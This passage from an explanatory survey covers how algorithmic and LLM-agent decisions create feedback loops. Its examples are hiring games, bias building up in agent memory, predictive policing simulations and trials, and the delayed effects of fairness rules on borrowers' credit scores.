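Wu and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, to 1.5 in four models. Three showed no significant improvement, and Qwen 2.5 72B still scored 0.91. Asking models to reason in writing before answering lowered most scores, but often by too little to rule out chance. The effect also appeared outside the original game, with an average index of 1.13 when models assigned refugees to Canadian cities and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to training camps.

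Lower odds of success made the models explore more. With a 10% success rate, Llama 4 Maverick's index was 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. GPT-4o did best under these odds, so the researchers gave it a more realistic version of the task, in which the success rate varied by job from 6% to 87%. Its index rose again to 0.82, or 0.60 with written reasoning.

Extra information about the applicants also lowered the index. In the refugee task, adding age and education reduced it by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. But the index measured stratification only by ethnic group, so some of the bias may have moved to age or education, which were assigned at random.

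The most effective change was to reward variety. The modified instructions offered a bonus of $1/(1+n)$ points for each hire, where $n$ is the number of people from the same group already hired for that class of job. The first Tufa hired for a class earns an extra point, the second earns half a point, and the third earns a third of a point. Nearly every model then stratified less than random assignment would, which is possible because an agent can deliberately rotate among groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased. Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, worked less well and less consistently.

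Like the uncertainty bonus in Li and colleagues' hiring algorithm, the bonus encourages an agent to try options it has rarely chosen, but it rewards variety even when the agent has nothing left to learn. When Wu and colleagues made each group truly suited to a different class of job, the bonus lowered the success rate. An employer would need to know whether such differences exist before deciding to use it.

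Another version of the game tested whether the models could find real differences between groups. Each group had a 90% success rate in one class of job and 75% to 85% in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 80 rounds did not help. The game was too short for any agent to do well. An agent that spread 80 hires evenly across groups and job classes would see only five people from each group in each class, and would pick out the best group only about 40% of the time, though the models still fell short of that.

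### Names that already carry meaning

The names of groups usually mean something to a model before it makes any decisions. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured how such meanings affect exploration in bandit problems with three options, whose average rewards were 75, 50 and 25. In a farming version, the options were fields called "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert". Sometimes the names matched the yields, and sometimes the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst fields. They scored regret from 0 (always choosing the best field) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

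OLMo 3.1 32B had a regret of 0.01 with helpful names and 0.97 with misleading ones, while Qwen3-32B's regret was 0.10 and 0.28. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15 in both cases, the same as a standard UCB algorithm, which does not see the names. The yields in these tests never varied, so trying each field once would have been enough to find the best one. In a harder task, recommending clothes, Gemini's regret also rose, from 0.07 with helpful names to 0.56 with misleading ones.

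A warning that the names might mislead increased exploration only slightly. Adding an instruction to explore had a much larger effect, but it usually raised regret when the names were accurate. With ten runs per condition, the exact figures are rough, though the gap between 0.01 and 0.97 is hard to attribute to noise. None of the options were people, but the result suggests that a stereotype from training could start the same kind of lock-in in a hiring agent.

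### Memory and written lessons

A bias that arises in one conversation can outlast it if the agent has a long-term memory, as many do. This memory is a store of past interactions from which software retrieves relevant items for later prompts. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, tested six models with three memory systems over 100 exchanges with a simulated user. Most of the user's requests were ordinary exam-style questions, but another model rewrote up to 30% of them to include a prejudiced anecdote or assumption.

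Every 20 exchanges, the researchers tested the agent on decisions such as estimating a worker's salary level. They drew these decisions from 3,776 scenarios in which only a trait such as race, age or religion varied. The agent could consult its memory during a test but not add to it. The researchers measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores on a 100-point scale, so two groups averaging 60 and 70 would give a value of 5.

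When 30% of requests were biased, this measure rose over 80 exchanges by 5.65 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the memory system Mem0 and by 1.72 with another, Letta. For Claude 3 Haiku, the increases were 0.72 with Mem0 and 0.23 with Letta. Prejudice about one trait also tended to spread to others. When the user expressed only one type of bias, scores for the other traits became more unequal in 70% of cases, compared with about half expected from random fluctuation. Age was an exception, since prejudice against older people often reduced the other biases.

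A standing instruction to ignore biased history had limited effect. Having a separate model label the biased memories worked better, cutting DeepSeek-V3.1's increase with Mem0 from 5.65 to 2.55. But the labeller had to be capable, and with the small Llama 3.2 3B the increase was 6.25. Ma and colleagues put the prejudice into the memory themselves, so their results concern how an agent retains and spreads a bias, not how it forms one from chance outcomes.

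Chance can enter an agent's memory when the agent writes its own lessons from experience. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 recent models choosing between two software tools. In each of 256 invented situations, a log of at least 180 runs per tool showed that one tool was clearly more reliable. A model read about a previous run in which an agent had used one of the tools, and wrote a lesson from it. The experiment had assigned that run's success or failure. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

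After a chance failure of the better tool, the models switched to the worse one 11.6% of the time when given the lesson written from that failure, and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note instead. The log and the information about the failure were the same in both cases. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no such effect. This matches the lending example, where the lasting damage came from bad luck. Some of the switching may have been reasonable, since a failure can be a sign that a tool has broken. When the log stated that failures were independent, the effect was about a quarter as large but did not disappear.

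Individual models differed widely from the average. Qwen 3.8 Max switched 39% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28%, but Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched. This is a reason to doubt that the hiring game's trend of newer models forming stronger biases has simply continued, though the tool experiment gave models far more evidence. Nakayashiki also changed the instructions for writing lessons. Telling the lesson writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced switching to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after success and failure, with an option to say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%.

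In each session of this study, the agent read one lesson about a tool, and read it only once. An employer's agent with only five past hires from a group to go on would have much less evidence to weigh against a bad lesson, so the effect could be larger, but the experiments did not measure this.

### From invented groups to real employers

Applicants in the hiring game have only a group label, without the other information a recruiter would see, so any pattern a model finds among them must be about groups. The model also learns each result immediately, whereas a company may wait months to find out whether a hire worked out and may never pass the result to the model. A model that screens each application in a new session, without memory, cannot form biases from the results of its own decisions, though it can still apply biases from training. The experiments are therefore most relevant to agents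 that record outcomes and consult them.

Invented groups also have real counterparts. An agent may sort people by categories that appear very little in its training data, such as a new college, a small town or a former employer. The hiring game suggests that early luck could matter most in these cases, and a benchmark built around race and gender would not cover them.

Records from deployed systems do not yet show how often this happens. Researchers who analysed 4 million applications to an AI screening tool found bias against Black and Asian candidates but did not yet know its cause (Stanford, 2026). They also found that, in some cases, candidates were rejected from several jobs more often than would be expected if each company had assessed them separately. Independent copies of an agent, like those in the hiring game, would tend to favour different groups, so an applicant rejected by one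 employer might do better with another. If the copies shared a memory, they could all come to reject the same people.

An auditor could adapt Ceross and Zhu's comparison of old and new models to test whether an agent learned its bias while making decisions. The auditor would have two copies of the agent evaluate the same applicants, one copy with its accumulated memory and one without.

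## Predictive policing and data that record where officers were sent

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and police departments send patrols to the places with the highest forecasts. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between reported incidents, which residents report, and discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol. Discovered incidents have the selective labels problem, because an area without patrols produces none of them, however much crime it has. Software that treats discovered incidents as a measure of crime can keep sending officers back to the same places.

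### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this problem using drug offences in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but in the 2010 police records, two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

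Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, at the time one of the largest vendors of such software. The algorithm comes from earthquake forecasting, where each quake raises the chance of aftershocks. For each square $n$ on a map of the city, the predicted crime rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_n(t)=\mu_n+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

where $\mu_n$ is the square's long-run rate and the $t_i$ are the times of its recorded incidents. Each incident raises the forecast by $\theta\omega$, and the increase then fades at a speed set by $\omega$. The formula does not use race or income, but it also ignores how many officers were in the square to record incidents.

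Over the simulated year of 2011, the algorithm targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all three groups. The historical records were already skewed, so this disparity could arise without a feedback loop, and an auditor with the same survey data could have found it on the first day.

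To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which officers observed 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the extra incidents went into the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares, relative to the rate elsewhere, rose increasingly above its level in the first simulation. Because Lum and Isaac chose the 20% figure themselves, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its real size.

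Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported PredPol's objection that it does not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study used the company's published algorithm, not its actual predictions for any city. The first objection is more serious because it means the Oakland results may not apply to crimes that victims usually report, such as burglary.

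### An urn with two kinds of ball

Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with an urn model. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, labelled with its area. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area on the label. The officer finds a crime there with probability $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$, depending on the area, and if so adds a ball with that area's label. In this first version, residents report no crimes.

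Let $x$ be area A's share of the balls, which is also the chance that the officer goes there. The probability that the next new ball is an A is

$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A+(1-x)\lambda_B}$$

If the crime rates are equal, this expression reduces to $x$. New records then arrive, on average, in the same proportions as the old ones, so the patrols don't tend towards an even split. The share fluctuates randomly at first and settles as balls accumulate. Its final value is drawn from the beta distribution $\text{Beta}(n_A,n_B)$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of balls at the start.

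For example, suppose the urn starts with six balls for A and four for B. Area A's final share of patrols will average 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and B will end up with more patrols than A in about a quarter of runs. If the urn starts with 600 and 400 balls, the standard deviation is only 1.5 points. When a department has a long crime record, chance therefore has little effect on the final shares, but the old 60–40 imbalance becomes practically permanent even though the two areas have the same amount of crime.

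When the crime rates differ, even slightly, the result is more extreme. If $\lambda_A$ is 10% and $\lambda_B$ is 11%, the odds that a new ball is an A are always 10/11 of the current ratio of A balls to B balls in the urn. A's share therefore tends to fall from any starting point. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches zero, so all patrols end up in area B even though it has only 52% of the crime.

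The shift in patrols from A to B can take decades, however. On average, B's records have to grow about 86-fold before A's share falls from 50% to 40%. If each area starts with ten records, that takes more than 35 years of daily patrols. The shift is faster when the crime rates are further apart or when the software discards old records, as PredPol's does. In a simulation based on the Oakland data, Ensign and colleagues gave each record a 1% chance of being removed each day. They compared the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, where estimated drug use was 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving nearly all of them.

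### What residents' reports change

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive from both areas every day, wherever the officer goes. Suppose that the crime rates are 0.1 in area A and 0.2 in area B, that residents' reports match these rates, and that the software gives discovered and reported incidents a weight of one half each. The expected daily additions to the urn are

$$\text{A: } 0.05x+0.05\qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.10(1-x)+0.10$$

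The first term in each expression comes from patrols and the second from reports. Area A has one third of the crime, so suppose that it starts with one third of the patrols. Its share of the new records is then only 28.6%, because B has both more crime and more officers to discover it. As A's share of patrols falls, its share of new records falls too, but by less and less. The two become equal when

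$$x=\frac{0.05+0.05x}{0.25-0.05x}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x^2-4x+1=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=2-\sqrt3\approx 0.268$$

Area A has 33.3% of the crime but receives 26.8% of the patrols. Without the reports, it would have ended up with none.

The remaining error depends on how much of the data comes from patrols. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that police learn of, and officers at the scene report about 6%. If discovered incidents are given a weight of 7% to match that ratio, area A receives 32.8% of patrols, which is almost correct. The proportions vary by type of crime, and drug offences rarely have a victim who calls the police. PredPol's point about feedback from patrols was therefore reasonable, but only if a department uses the software solely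 for crimes that the public reports.

### Correcting the data before the software sees them

The urn model goes wrong because it counts incidents without adjusting for how many patrols it took to find them. Ensign and colleagues fix this by discarding some discovered incidents before they reach the software. They discard a larger share of incidents from areas that were more likely to receive a patrol.

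Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10% and the officer goes to A on 900 days out of 1,000. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The filter discards 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's, which leaves nine from each. In general, the expected additions become $x(1-x)\lambda_A$ and $(1-x)x\lambda_B$. The patrol shares cancel out, and the records grow in proportion to the crime rates. The method is closely related to inverse propensity weighting, which lenders can use to learn from randomised loans.

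When the data also include residents' reports, the filter applies only to the discovered incidents. In the example with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, B then gains exactly twice as many records as A at any value of $x$, so A's share settles at the correct 33.3%. (Ensign and colleagues also give extra weight to reports from the area without a patrol, which this example does not need.)

The filter does not require access to the software's code, so a department could apply it to a commercial product. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs of one year each. Without the filter, patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct level. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the correct level. Some fluctuation is unavoidable because the filter discards data, including 82 of the 100 incidents in the example above.

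The correction also relies on several assumptions:

- The department assigns patrols at random, with known probabilities. A department that always patrols the highest-ranked squares has no discovered incidents from the others to correct, like a lender that has never lent to a group.
- Officers are equally good at discovering crime in both areas.
- Residents in both areas report the same share of crimes.
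- Patrols do not change the amount of crime.

Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting rates differ in reality and that their solution might fail as a result. The last assumption also fits policing poorly, because departments send out patrols largely to prevent crime.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, examined what happens when the software uses only victims' reports but victims in some districts report less often. They used a survey by the chamber of commerce in Bogotá, Colombia, which asked roughly 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts.

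Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then deleted the unreported crimes. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining data and had it choose the 50 most dangerous kilometre-wide squares in the city on each of 189 days. Because they had simulated the crimes, they could compare the model's choices with the true hot spots.

Usaquén had the city's highest victimisation rate, 18%, and its lowest reporting rate, 13%. The model gave it only 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims went to the police, received 126.1% of its correct number. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed on average 2.7 times as much crime as a square in Kennedy before the model selected it.

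Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate mostly corrected the number of hot spots per district. But the corrected forecasts often pointed to the wrong squares within a district, because the correction multiplies the forecast for every square there by the same factor and cannot show where the unreported crimes occurred. To fix that, a city would need a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

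The Bogotá simulation has no feedback from patrols, so the bias is present from the start. A one-shot audit could detect it, but only with a victim survey, because the police records look complete on their own. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check that looks for areas whose reporting profile differs from that of areas with otherwise similar crime records. This check can identify areas to investigate, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

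It is also hard to guess which groups will lose out. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where victim and attacker were both Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. Unequal reporting could therefore send too many patrols to some Black neighbourhoods and leave other communities with too little protection.

### Three systems in Baltimore

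Police departments directed patrols to hot spots long before they had predictive software, so a new system's disparities should be compared with those of the old one. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with real crime records from Baltimore. It simulates PredPol's algorithm and two versions of traditional hot-spot mapping, which smooths past incidents into a map of crime density. One version uses the last month of records and the other a longer history, starting with a year.

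Each simulation covered 300 days from January 2019. An officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, two officers had a 75% chance between them, and so on. The next day's forecast used the detected crimes. In four of the eight scenarios, it also used a random 40% of all crimes to represent residents' reports. The scenarios also varied the number of officers (40 or 400) and the data (all crimes or only aggravated assaults).

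PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes, averaged over the run, in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest average racial gap in patrols in five scenarios, and the smallest gap in patrols relative to crime in six. But its disparities tended to grow. The table shows in how many of the eight scenarios each measure got worse during the run.

| Measure | PredPol | One-month map | Long-history map |
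|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in patrols relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of patrols | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A city that compared average disparities over these 300 days would probably choose PredPol, while one that compared trends might prefer the map with the longer history. Semsar and colleagues warn that the ranking could change in a longer run.

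Some of the racial gaps narrowed because one racial group's neighbourhoods started with more patrols and the system then shifted patrols towards the other's, not because it was correcting itself. Semsar and colleagues measured the absolute size of the gap, which shrinks to zero as patrols shift and then grows again as the second group becomes the more heavily patrolled. An auditor who tested the system near the crossing point would find almost perfect parity, and one who tested it well before and well after could find the same gap twice without noticing that the more heavily patrolled group had changed.

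PredPol's algorithm shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults, but when it used data on all crimes, it shifted them towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios. These results contrast with those from Oakland and suggest that a city cannot rely on another city's audit.

The study has important limits. It treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred, gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and assumes that patrols do not deter anyone. All eight scenarios include the feedback, so there is no scenario without it for comparison. Crime in Baltimore changed with the seasons and for other reasons during those 300 days, and some of the trends in the table may reflect those changes instead of the feedback.

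### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles Police Department divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed the arrests from that trial. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

Each day, officers received a map marking 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. Each box was 500 feet by 500 feet. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from the algorithm or from the division's own crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The analysis covered 124 days in one division, 152 in another and 234 in the third.

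The racial and ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division did not rise on algorithm days. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

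The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that replacing the analyst's map with the algorithm's did not cause a large same-day change in the racial mix of arrests. It doesn't show that either map was fair, because there was no comparison with patrols that ignored crime records. The non-significant result also doesn't rule out a modest difference. Arrests made up only 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public, which numbered about 1.5 million a year, and Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest.

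The trial's design also makes it unsuitable for detecting a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division, so both maps drew on the same growing crime history. If Monday's patrols distorted the records, the distortion would affect Tuesday's map whichever method produced it, and comparing the two kinds of day would cancel it out. Running the same trial for longer would not solve this. To detect a loop, a department would have to assign whole districts to one method or the other, keep their data separate, and follow them long enough that most of the training data came from the trial itself. PredPol's suggested training window is 365 days, but the longest of the three experiments lasted 239.

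### When patrols prevent crime

If patrols deter crime, they can reverse the loop, because a visit then reduces the number of records from an area. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found signs of the loop running in both directions in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added two types of burglary to the data, which changed the boxes that officers received. The software kept generating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers had seen with similar ones they had not.

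Serious property and violent crime fell by nearly 30%, or about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in each shift, and did not appear to move to neighbouring boxes. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence was weaker. A system trained on burglaries and robberies would therefore tend to move patrols elsewhere after a successful deployment, while a system trained on offences that officers discover themselves would tend to send them back to the same boxes.

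Jabri also found a racial disparity that the Los Angeles trial had not. In and around the boxes that officers received, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not among Black people. Jabri compared patrolled boxes with unpatrolled ones, while the trial compared two ways of choosing boxes, so both results could be correct if extra patrols affect racial groups unequally however the boxes are chosen. But Jabri had no direct data on where officers went and relied on where the software told them to go.

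### Use in 2026

American police still buy software that forecasts where crime will occur. Atlas of Surveillance's *Worcester Police Department* page lists ResourceRouter, SoundThinking's patrol-management system, as predictive policing in use in Worcester, Massachusetts. The police chief of East Chicago, Indiana, told Police1 that ResourceRouter helped the department cope after losing 45% of its officers. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (Spitler, 2026) reports that police departments have also bought Gotham, Palantir's data analysis platform, on assurances that it can pinpoint likely crime locations. Most small and mid-sized departments are only beginning to use AI of any kind, according to the National Policing Institute.

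Other systems select people or vehicles instead of places. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that scans records from licence-plate readers and flags cars with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to pull over. Teams at the Department of Homeland Security use financial activity to flag people for stops and searches. Immigration officers also use a Palantir tool called ELITE, which maps potential deportation targets and gives a confidence score for each address. One officer who had used ELITE to choose where to conduct a raid testified that he did not know what data its recommendations came from.

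These newer systems could be more vulnerable to feedback than burglary forecasts. People rarely call the police to report drugs in a stranger's car, so the evidence about whether a flag was correct comes almost entirely from the stops. Software retrained on those results is like the urn without residents' reports. An agency would have to record the stops that found nothing just to measure how often the flags are right. It would also need comparable results for drivers the software had not flagged to find out whether the software is better than chance.

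## Lending decisions that change borrowers' later credit scores

Repaying a loan usually improves a borrower's credit record, and defaulting damages it, so a lender can widen the gap between two groups even if it knows every applicant's true chance of repaying. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that a lender that enforces demographic parity or equal opportunity may approve so many people who go on to default that the disadvantaged group's average credit score falls. An auditor who checks only the lending decisions will find that they comply with the rule and will miss the later drop in scores.

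### One round of lending

The model has two groups, of which group A is disadvantaged. For each group $j$, $\pi_j(x)$ is the share of members with credit score $x$, and the policy $\tau_j(x)$ is the share of those people whom the lender approves. Someone with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$. If the lender gains $u_+$ on a repaid loan and $u_-$ (a negative number) on a default, its expected profit on a loan is

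$$u(x)=u_+\rho(x)+u_-(1-\rho(x))$$

The expected change in the borrower's score has the same form, with $c_+$ for the points gained by repaying and $c_-$ for the points lost by defaulting:

$$\Delta(x)=c_+\rho(x)+c_-(1-\rho(x))$$

Refused applicants keep the scores they had, so the average score in group $j$ changes by

$$\Delta\mu_j=\sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues assume that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying then gains $0.9\times75-0.1\times150=52.5$ points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 15. Borrowers break even at a two-thirds chance of repaying. The lender from the opening example, which earns \$100 on a repaid loan and loses \$400 on a default, breaks even at 80%.

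### The outcome curve

Suppose group A has 100 members in five bands of 20, and the lender approves the best risks first.

| Chance of repaying in the band | Expected score change per borrower | Share of group approved, down to this band | Average change across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 70% | +7.5 | 40% | +12.0 |
| 60% | −15.0 | 60% | +9.0 |
| 50% | −37.5 | 80% | +1.5 |
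| 40% | −60.0 | 100% | −10.5 |

Plotting the last column against the share approved gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. It rises to a single peak and then falls, because each additional borrower is riskier than the one before. They divide the curve into zones by comparing each point with the change in the group's average score under a lender that cared only about profit. Here that lender would approve the top band and raise the group's average score by 10.5 points.

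Approving between 20% and 50% of the group raises its average score by more than 10.5 points, which is relative improvement. Between 50% and 82.5%, the average still rises, but by less than 10.5 points, which is relative harm. Above 82.5%, the average falls, which is active harm. Approving fewer than 20% can also cause relative harm.

### Why profit can be safer than parity

The profit-maximising lender can't cause active harm in this example, because it approves only people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and their scores can all be expected to rise. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds generally under the assumption that any loan with a positive expected profit also has a positive expected effect on the borrower's score. In the linear model, this means that the ratio of the loss on a default to the gain on a repayment must be larger for the lender than for the borrower. Here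 the ratio is 4 for the lender and 2 for the borrower. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary loans, since a bank can lose the whole amount it lent but earns only the interest. It would fail for a lender that lost just \$150 on a default, perhaps because it had charged large fees up front. That lender would break even at a 60% chance of repayment and would approve some people whose scores could be expected to fall.

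Demographic parity is a fairness rule that requires a lender to approve the same share of group A as of group B. Suppose group B has 900 members, of whom 810 have a 95% chance of repaying and 90 have a 40% chance. Without the rule, the lender approves the 810, or 90% of the group. With the rule, each extra percentage point up to 90% adds nine loans to group B, worth \$675 in expected profit, and one loan to group A, which loses at most \$200. The lender therefore approves 90% of both groups, and group A's average score falls by 4.5 points.

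If group B had only 100 members, with the same mix of risks, each extra point would add one loan in each group. The \$75 from group B would cover the expected loss of \$50 on a borrower in group A's 70% band, but not the \$100 loss in the 60% band. The lender would stop at 40%, which happens to be the peak of group A's outcome curve. The same rule can therefore be the best policy for a group or a harmful one, depending on the group's size. Small minorities are at greater risk of harm, because overlending to them costs the lender little.

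Equal opportunity does even worse in the version with 900 people. The lender approves about 95.5% of the people in group B who would repay. To match that rate, it has to approve 93 of the 100 people in group A, and group A's average score then falls by 6.3 points. The ranking reverses with other score distributions. Liu and colleagues show, for example, that if the two groups' distributions have the same shape but one is lower, demographic parity can cause active harm under some conditions where equal opportunity brings improvement. They conclude that neither criterion is safer in general.

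Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, which demographic parity never does in this model. For example, 30 of the 100 people in disadvantaged group A might have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 70 a 5% chance, while the 100 people in group B are split evenly between 90% and 60%. A profit-maximising lender approves 30 people in group A and 50 in group B, but its true positive rate is 89% in group A and only 60% in group B. To equalise these rates, as equal opportunity requires, the lender loses the least profit by refusing about ten of the group A applicants with a 95% chance of repaying, each of whom could have expected to gain 64 credit score points.

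### The FICO experiments

To see whether such cases are plausible, Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which run from 300 to 850. (Researchers usually call this the FICO dataset, though the scores are from TransUnion, a credit bureau.) The dataset also records whether each person fell at least 90 days behind on a debt during the following 18 to 24 months. Liu and colleagues used this to estimate repayment rates by score for white and Black people. They modeled a population that was 82% white and 18% Black.

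When a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average credit score, while equal opportunity and pure profit maximisation raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, none of the policies lowered it. At that ratio, a lender needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it is cautious with white applicants too, and matching their approval rate requires fewer risky loans to Black applicants. If both lenders followed demographic parity, an auditor measuring it would find a gap of zero at each and could not tell which one was lowering Black borrowers' scores.

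The score distributions and repayment rates in these experiments are real, but the score changes of +75 and −150 are assumptions, because the data show who fell behind on a debt but not how a loan affected anyone's score. The experiments are good evidence that active harm does not require an unusual population, but weaker evidence about how often it occurs.

The results are more favourable to fairness rules when the lender's information is biased. If a lender systematically underestimates group A's scores, it approves too few of the group's members under both profit maximisation and demographic parity, and usually under equal opportunity too. Liu and colleagues point out that a rule that increases lending is then more likely to help the group and less likely to result in too much lending. An auditor would therefore want to know whether the scores understate the group's ability to repay before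 recommending such a rule.

### Running the model for many rounds

Liu and colleagues studied only one round of lending, partly because economic conditions might outweigh the lender's influence over longer periods. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the lending problem to many rounds with ML-fairness-gym, an open-source set of simulations. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists four of its environments: lending, college admissions, vaccine allocation, and deciding which sites to monitor for incidents.

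*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a lending environment in which the bank is the agent. At each step, the bank sees an applicant's credit score and group, then approves or refuses the loan. The environment randomly determines whether the borrower repays or defaults and adjusts their score, and the same person may apply again later. One agent set its thresholds to maximise profit, and another set them to maximise profit subject to equal opportunity.

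Over 100 steps, the equal-opportunity agent sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group. That group's credit fell further than the other's, and the final gap was wider than under the profit-maximising agent. In the FICO experiments, those two policies had nearly the same effect on the Black group after one round. The simulations used different populations, so the number of rounds may not be the only reason for the difference. But a small amount of overlending can accumulate, because defaults in one round lower the group's scores for the next.

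The equal-opportunity agent also gave the disadvantaged group considerably more loans, which would not count in the agent's favour in a one-round analysis of scores. Srinivasan notes that either agent could be better for the group, depending on whether welfare is measured by credit scores or access to loans. Equalising true positive rates at every step also failed to equalise them over the whole run.

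The gym's developers warn on the *Environments* page of its documentation that these are toy examples and that good results in them do not show that a system is fit for real use. The lending environment, for instance, leaves out recessions. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) adds to this environment a drift term that can move a person's qualification up or down one step whatever the bank decides.

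Profit maximisation protects borrowers only while the lender's predictions are roughly right, and a recession could make them wrong. If everyone's chance of repaying fell by 15 percentage points before the lender updated its estimates, borrowers at its 80% cut-off would have a 65% chance of repaying, and their credit scores would fall by 3.75 points on average.

### The cost of being refused

In Liu and colleagues' model, refusal does not change an applicant's score, though a growing gap between groups can still reflect the opportunities that refused people miss. They acknowledge that a refused credit enquiry may lower a score slightly, but consider the effect small next to that of a default. These small drops could add up, because a refused applicant may apply to several other lenders and trigger an enquiry each time, as She, Biswas and colleagues (2025) note in *FairSense*.

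Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is larger and every refusal lowers the borrower's score by 20 points. In the table above, the profit-maximising lender refuses 80 people, and the group's average score now falls by 5.5 points instead of rising by 10.5. The peak of the curve moves from 40% to 60% approval, because a borrower in the 60% band loses 15 points with a loan and 20 without one. Liu and colleagues' results do not hold in this example, because they require that the profit-maximising policy do no active harm.

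In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) included a possible penalty for refusal in their model and asked when a fairer policy would also leave the lender better off after deployment. Their lender gives some weight to reducing the burden on whichever group is worse off, and increasing that weight never reduces lending to either group. Suppose that lending to a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point makes the applicant a less costly future customer than refusing would. They prove that a lender giving fairness little or no weight could then choose some larger weight that would leave both the lender and its applicants at least as well off afterwards.

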